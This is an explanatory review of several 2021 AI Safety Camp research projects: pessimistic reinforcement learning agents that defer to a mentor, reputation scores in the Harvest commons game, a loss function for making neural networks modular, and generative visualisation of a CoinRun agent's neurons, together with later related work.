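A reinforcement learning agent normally finds out what is dangerous by trying it, which is no use if the first mistake is fatal. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent for this situation. It considers many world-models, each of which is a complete hypothesis about what its actions will lead to, and it updates their probabilities as it gains experience. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, such as 0.95, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

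π = argmax_π min_{ν ∈ M_β} V_ν(π)

Here M_β is the set of models the agent has kept, and V_ν(π) is the expected future reward from policy π if model ν is true.

Such an agent has little reason to try anything new, so it also has a mentor, who can act in its place. At each step, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy, according to how probable it thinks they are, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It lets the mentor act if that reward is greater than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

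Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of its asking for help approaches zero. They also proved a safety result about disasters that have never happened. Suppose one of the agent's world-models matches the real world except that all rewards stop for good once a certain disaster occurs. Nothing that happens before the disaster can distinguish this model from the truth. As long as the model is in M_β, any plan that causes the disaster has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't have to define the disaster, as long as their set of models is rich enough to include a model like this one.

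The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the disaster is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives to that warning model. If w is 0.01, a β of 0.999 limits the risk to 10%, but a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 5, which guarantees nothing because no probability can be greater than 1. In a large set of models, w could be much smaller than 0.01, and β would have to be even closer to 1.

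But more pessimism makes the agent less useful. *Safety cases for Pessimism* points out that an agent can't act at all if every possible action could plausibly end badly. Watching a mentor helps because it shows the agent that some courses of action are fine.

The design is also impossible to run in most settings. The set of models could include every world that a computer program can simulate, and what happens in each may depend on the agent's entire history. The agent would have to keep updating the probability of every model and plan ahead in each one it kept. Cohen and Hutter wrote that this is feasible only when the set of models is very simple.

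### From world-models to quantiles

The team began a faithful version of Cohen and Hutter's agent. Their code repository, j-bernardi's *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the agent's environment as finished and the agent itself as on hold. The team got further with a substitute they called Distributional Q-Learning, or DistQL.

In ordinary Q-learning, the agent estimates a value, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. It updates these estimates as it receives rewards, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. DistQL also works without a world-model, but it keeps a distribution of plausible Q-values for each action and chooses using a quantile below the median. With the 10% quantile, for example, it uses a value that, by its own estimate, has only a 10% chance of being too high. The distribution represents the agent's uncertainty, so it narrows with experience. The agent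 may therefore avoid an unfamiliar action even if its average Q-value is high.

The following made-up example uses Cohen and Hutter's hand-over rule but replaces the worst case with the 10% quantile. It assumes the distributions are bell-shaped, so the 10% quantile lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average.

1. The agent has rarely tried a shortcut. Its average estimate is 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the quantile is 0.80 − 1.28 × 0.30 = 0.42.
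2. It knows the long way better. The average is 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the quantile is 0.47. The agent prefers the long way, although the shortcut has the higher average.
3. It estimates that the mentor would get 0.60, and the random amount is 0.05. Since 0.60 is more than 0.47 + 0.05, it lets the mentor act.
4. After more experience, the standard deviation for the long way is down to 0.02 and the quantile is up to 0.57. Now 0.60 is less than 0.57 + 0.05, so the agent acts by itself.

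This takes much less computation than planning in thousands of possible worlds, but the safety proof does not automatically apply. The proof relies on a world-model in which the disaster ends all rewards, and DistQL has no world-models. Its initial distributions and the way it updates them determine whether it gives a low enough value to a disaster it has never seen.

### The cliffs

The team tested DistQL in a small grid with cliffs around the edge. Rewards and movements were partly random, and an agent that stepped over the edge would get zero reward forever. The mentor moved at random but never stepped off. The agent asked for help less and less and eventually stopped asking. It never fell, and it eventually earned more reward than the mentor.

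A mentor that moves at random is easy to outperform. Cohen and Hutter had used a similar mentor in one of their proofs. It flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, although heads always gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. They had informal reasons to expect that the agent would also outperform a more capable mentor, but no general proof.

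The grid also suits the method because it has few enough squares for the agent to keep a separate distribution for every action on every square, and to return to the same square many times. Cohen and Hutter noted that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees exactly the same situation twice. It would have to judge new situations by their similarity to old ones, and a wrong judgement could make it confident about something dangerous. The experiment shows that a form of pessimism that needs little computation can work, but it does not address this difficulty.

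Some team members wanted to go on to cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The positions and angles vary continuously, so a table of situations is not enough. They planned to estimate the quantiles with gated linear networks, a type of neural network. In the repository, j-bernardi lists the continuous version as work in progress and another attempt with neural networks as on hold. The camp's list of research outputs contains the team's code but no paper or blog post, so the cliff grid remains the team's main result.

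Cohen also had trouble making pessimistic reinforcement learning work in practice. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, he called it "tricky" and said that "something's not working".

### Relying on a mentor

A pessimistic agent's safety depends on its mentor. The proof covers only things that have never happened before, so if the mentor causes a disaster once, the agent may later repeat it. But the mentor only has to avoid causing disasters, which is easier than recognising danger in someone else's plans. A mentor that walks at random but never steps off a cliff is safe by construction, whereas a human mentor would be asked for help mainly in unfamiliar situations, where people also make mistakes.

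Asking for help may be less useful against goal misgeneralization, because an agent can be confident and still pursue the wrong goal. Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut, Khanh Nguyen and Mohamad Danesh tested whether asking when uncertain would help anyway. According to a 2024 notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, the answer was "mostly yes", but the methods still had substantial weaknesses.

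Theoretical work has also continued with *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), which argues that algorithms that try every possible behaviour are unsuitable when the stakes are high. In the version that Plaut presented at Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, the agent can ask a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations, and this combination lets it learn safely even when some errors are permanent. It also addresses the problem that the cliff grid avoided, since the agent no longer has to learn about every situation separately.

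## Reputation among agents, and two attempts to look inside networks

The projects on reputation, modular networks and visualising agents each ended with a negative or unfinished result. The last two were in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

### Apples that need neighbours

A common-pool resource is one that anybody can use and nobody fully controls, such as the fish in a lake. Whoever catches an extra fish keeps all of it, but everyone shares the damage to the stock. This leads to the tragedy of the commons, in which each person has a reason to keep fishing even though they would all catch more in the long run if everyone held back.

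Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built a game around this problem, which the camp team called Harvest. Agents move around a grid and earn a reward for every apple they pick. An apple can grow back in the same place, but its chances depend on how many apples remain within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
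|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

When an agent picks the last apple in a patch, the patch is gone until the game resets, which happens after at most 1,000 steps. Agents can also tag a rival with a beam, which removes the rival from the game for 25 steps. Tagging earns nothing and takes time they could have spent picking apples.

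At first, Perolat's agents moved at random and left plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they picked so well that they stripped the grid halfway through each game, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had at first. The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500 because the agents had started tagging each other, so fewer of them were picking at any one time. With the tagging beam disabled, they used up the apples much sooner.

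Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski (2021), in *AISC5 Retrospective*, found this an alarming way to save a commons and looked for a more peaceful one.

### Adding a reputation

The team wrote its own version of Harvest and trained ten agents, each trying to maximize only its own reward. Each agent saw the part of the grid in front of it as layers marking apples, walls and other agents. The team added a layer showing the reputation score of every agent in view. A central program calculated these scores by fixed rules and updated them at every step.

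An agent's score fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed near one without picking it. The change was largest for isolated apples, which matter most for regrowth. The team also tried lowering the score whenever one agent tagged another.

Reputation did not directly affect an agent's reward. Other researchers had rewarded agents for sustainability, but Dougherty and his teammates doubted that persuading people to harvest less would solve most real shortages. They hoped the agents would learn to tag greedy rivals and leave considerate ones alone, so that being greedy would no longer benefit them.

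They compared agents that had neither the beam nor reputations, agents that had only the beam, and agents that had both. Reputation slightly reduced the rate of tagging but had a negligible effect on rewards, equality and sustainability (the average time step at which the agents picked their apples). Removing the beam made a much bigger difference. Dougherty and colleagues mention three trials, which suggests one training run per condition, so the small drop in tagging could be due to chance.

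Their abstract nevertheless says that the system "promotes multi-agent cooperation", which nothing in the results supports. It also says that a reputation system can give agents an incentive to harvest more sustainably. The team's text in the June summary by AI Safety Camp says this in almost the same words, so the abstract probably describes what the team had hoped to show.

The beam also had different effects in the two versions of the game. In the team's version it increased total reward but made the harvest less sustainable, while in Perolat's it improved both reward and sustainability. Dougherty and colleagues did not explain the difference. Because of it, their negative result may not hold for the original game.

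### Why reputation made no difference

The agents never learned that cooperating with cooperators or acting against defectors would increase their rewards. The team suspected that the ten policies were too similar for the agents to learn to treat each other differently, and it was not clear that greedier agents were tagged more often. Violence was associated with higher total rewards, although the team had assumed the opposite.

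Another problem with the tagging rule was that it lowered an agent's reputation for every tag, even for tagging a greedy rival. An agent that did what the team hoped for would have ended up with a worse score. Game theorists have found that the rules best at sustaining cooperation do the opposite. Under "stern judging", for example, an agent gets a good reputation for cooperating with good agents and for refusing to cooperate with bad ones.

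Even a better rule might not have been enough. In May 2021, as the camp was ending, *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) presented an experiment with ten agents in a much simpler game. Two agents met at random, and each chose whether to lose 1 so that the other would gain b. A central observer assigned reputations by stern judging. With b = 5, a model in which agents copy their more successful peers predicts about 70% cooperation. The reinforcement learning agents cooperated hardly more than under a useless rule, and even with b = 10 they reached only about 40%.

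These agents had mostly learned to ignore reputations and never cooperate. This outcome is stable because a good reputation is worth nothing if other agents ignore it, so an agent that pays to acquire one loses money. Harvest adds another obstacle, because tagging a greedy agent may help the whole group, but only the tagger gives up time to do it.

Anastassacos and colleagues did get their agents to cooperate by both adding some agents with a fixed strategy that made good use of reputations and giving the others an extra reward for strategies that would do well against copies of themselves. Dougherty's team had deliberately avoided this kind of extra reward.

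The team spent several months, most of the camp, building its version of Harvest. It ran the first reputation experiment so late that it had little time to try alternatives before the final presentations. In retrospect, the team thought it could have modified DeepMind's version instead. It did gain an environment that is easy to customise and a lot of practice in debugging.

A reader on LessWrong asked whether agents could learn how to assign reputations, since the team had written the rules by hand. Other researchers have since tried this in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agents learned to rate their neighbours, and cooperation gradually became more rewarding than defection, although it died out when the temptation to defect was too strong. However, each agent's reward depended partly on its neighbours' opinion of it.

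*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no such reward. The agents learn from the game's rewards both how to rate others and how to act, although training also pulls each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours' ratings. Groups of ten developed shared standards and cooperated. In one game, an agent can give up some of its own reward to help a partner. In another, two agents pick up coins on a small grid. Each coin is worth 1 to whoever takes it, but taking one in the partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2.

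In both games, the harm falls immediately on one identifiable partner, whereas in Harvest the loss from picking an isolated apple falls on everyone and shows up later. The work by Song and colleagues is therefore encouraging, but it does not settle whether reputation can protect a shared resource.

### Dividing a network into modules

Logan Smith, Viktor Rehnberg, Vlado Baca, Philip Blagoveschensky and Viktor Petukhov wanted to make neural networks more modular, so that groups of neurons would have separate functions. An outside collaborator who goes by Gurkenglas helped them.

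To find such groups, one first has to decide when two neurons are similar. The team experimented with three measures:

- **Joint activation.** Two neurons are similar if they tend to be active on the same inputs.
- **Jacobian correlation.** A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, which show how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Two neurons are similar if their derivatives follow the same pattern.
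- **Mutual information.** Two neurons are similar if the activation of one reveals a lot about the activation of the other.

For two activations X and Y, mutual information is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero if the neurons are independent, and it can reveal relationships that correlation misses. Suppose X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y is always X². The correlation is zero, but the mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is everything there is to know about Y.

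The choice of measure matters because neurons can be similar in one respect and different in another. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, a later study by other researchers, distinguishes "upstream" similarity, in how neurons respond to inputs, from "downstream" similarity, in how they affect the output. For example, two neurons that respond to the same pictures may push the network towards opposite answers. Joint activation measures upstream similarity, while a Jacobian can measure either kind, depending on which derivatives it contains.

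The next step was spectral clustering. The method treats the similarities as links of different strengths and gives each neuron i a number x_i, so that strongly linked neurons get similar numbers. It does this by making the following sum over all pairs as small as possible:

Σ w_ij · (x_i − x_j)²

Here w_ij is the similarity between neurons i and j. The numbers must add up to zero and have a fixed overall size, or the method could give every neuron the same number. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, while B and C have a similarity of 0.1 and the other pairs have none. The best numbers for A, B, C and D are in the proportions 1, 0.9, −0.9 and −1, so the method puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other.

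The project's name, "Modularity Loss Function", refers to the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A term in the loss function that penalises poorly separated groups would push a network to become modular as it learns.

The team recognised that a modular network is not necessarily easier to understand. Even if its groups of neurons interact little, each group might still do part of every task in a way that makes no sense to a human. The team therefore looked into two ways to check whether the modules were easier to interpret than other sets with the same number of neurons. One was masking, which means switching off parts of a network to see which tasks it can still do. The other was generating images that strongly activate a whole group.

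The team ran out of time before it could combine the pieces, and its summary gives no results. The members planned to continue over the summer, but apparently never published a fuller account. The camp returned to the subject in 2022 with different people, who studied how to measure modularity and what causes it. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects their posts.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues later ran the kind of experiment the 2021 team had in mind, reported in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025). They used spectral clustering to show that the groups in ordinary trained networks are highly entangled, then trained networks with a penalty for interactions between groups. The groups did not specialise in particular tasks any more than before, which supports the 2021 team's caution. But the networks formed smaller circuits (the parts of a network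 that carry out a particular computation), so researchers have less to examine.

### Simulating the agent's world

Lee Sharkey, Daniel Braun, Joe Kwon and Max Chiswick wanted to find out what the neurons in an agent respond to. In networks that classify images, researchers can use feature visualisation. They start with an image x, often random noise, and calculate how the activation a of a chosen neuron would change if each pixel changed slightly. Then they adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that increases the activation, and repeat:

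x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is a small step size. The final image shows what activates the neuron most. The method requires every operation between the pixels and the neuron to have a derivative, as each does in a neural network.

An agent is harder to study because what it sees depends on what it did earlier. If it presses a light switch, its visual neurons react to the light, but no connection inside the network links the action to that reaction. The link runs through the environment. Leaving aside the agent's own memory, the effect of an action u at time t on a neuron's activation h one step later is

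∂h_(t+1)/∂u_t = ∂h_(t+1)/∂o_(t+1) · ∂o_(t+1)/∂u_t

where o is what the agent sees. The network provides the first factor on the right. The second is the derivative of the game itself, and most games, including CoinRun, have no such derivative.

Earlier researchers had worked around this by studying single moments. *Understanding RL vision* showed which objects in a CoinRun picture raise or lower an agent's value estimate. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) used a trained model to generate game scenes with chosen properties, such as risky situations, but each scene was a single picture, so it could not show how behaviour unfolds.

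At the final weekend, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues, in *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, presented a way to generate whole sequences. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses examples into short lists of numbers and learns to rebuild them. Once it is trained, new lists produce new, realistic examples. In this case the examples were stretches of CoinRun, and the part that rebuilds them, the decoder, contained both a simulator of the game and the agent:

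1. The simulator uses the list of numbers to produce a picture of the game.
2. The agent sees the picture and chooses an action.
3. The simulator takes the action into account and produces the next picture, and so on.

The agent stayed fixed during this training, so the decoder only had to learn how the game works. Because the simulator is a neural network, it supplies the missing derivative. The team could pick any neuron at any moment, trace its activation back through the agent and the game, and adjust the list of numbers to raise or lower that activation.

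### What the team found in the agent

The team generated sequences in which the agent's value estimate was high, low, rising or falling, and others in which the agent performed a chosen series of actions. The pictures were not yet sharp enough.

When the team did the same for single neurons in the agent's memory, the sequences were hard to interpret. The neurons encoded several features at once and represented different things in different contexts. Neuroscientists have found similar "mixed selectivity" in animals. The team therefore moved on to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

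A made-up example shows why this can help. Suppose one neuron's activation is s + b and another's is s − b, where s stands for a nearby buzzsaw and b for a nearby box. Each neuron's activation depends on both objects, but half the sum of the two activations is s and half their difference is b, so two directions represent the objects separately.

An unfinished article, *Saliency as causality*, extends the work. It lists no authors, but it very probably comes from this team, because it describes the same simulator with a fixed agent inside, and Braun's personal page, *About me*, mentions an article in progress about the neural mechanisms of behaviour in reinforcement learning agents.

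According to the draft, the simulator stayed roughly realistic even with an untrained agent or a program that only jumped to the right. This suggests it had learned the game and not just the habits of one agent. To look for directions, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. The sequences they generated for directions looked more meaningful than those for single neurons.

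They then tested their interpretation by changing the agent's memory. In CoinRun, boxes are safe to land on and buzzsaws are deadly. Whenever the agent's memory moved in the buzzsaw direction, the researchers moved it in the box direction instead, and the agent jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is stronger evidence than a picture that looks meaningful, because the researchers predicted a change in behaviour and then produced it. But the draft has "TODO" where the statistics should be, so readers can't tell how large the effect was.

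A second test is harder to interpret. According to the draft, the agent jumped to its death more often when the direction for a plain chasm replaced the one for a chasm with an island, as if it expected to land on the island. That explanation would make sense if the island direction had replaced the plain one.

The simulator also sometimes continued the game after the agent had reached the coin. Such errors matter because a search for extreme activations may exploit a flaw in the simulator instead of revealing something about the agent. The researchers had removed the background images to make the game easier to learn. A more complicated game, CaveFlyer, seemed too difficult for a model of that size, though they thought a more modern model would do better.

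The draft also suggests using the simulator to correct agents, though this remained a proposal. Researchers could search for sequences in which an agent places a high value on something people consider bad, then retrain the agent inside the simulation to avoid it.

### Later interpretability work

Sharkey, who also worked on the goal misgeneralization paper, was already studying how to interpret agents before the camp. In a CV from March 2021, Sharkey (2021) lists a $44,668 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund for this research, which began in 2019.

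Sharkey and Braun went on to Conjecture, an AI safety company, and then helped found Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems. At Conjecture, Sharkey worked on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They address a difficulty much like the one in the CoinRun agent, since a network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

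Directions have also turned out to have problems. ML Anthology's *Sharkey, Lee* lists him as a co-author of a 2025 paper whose title states its conclusion, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. He now leads a team at the interpretability company Goodfire that works on parameter decomposition. This method splits up a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, which invites people to join this research, Sharkey writes that the team has used the method to identify circuits but is "not yet confident" that it has found the right type of description.
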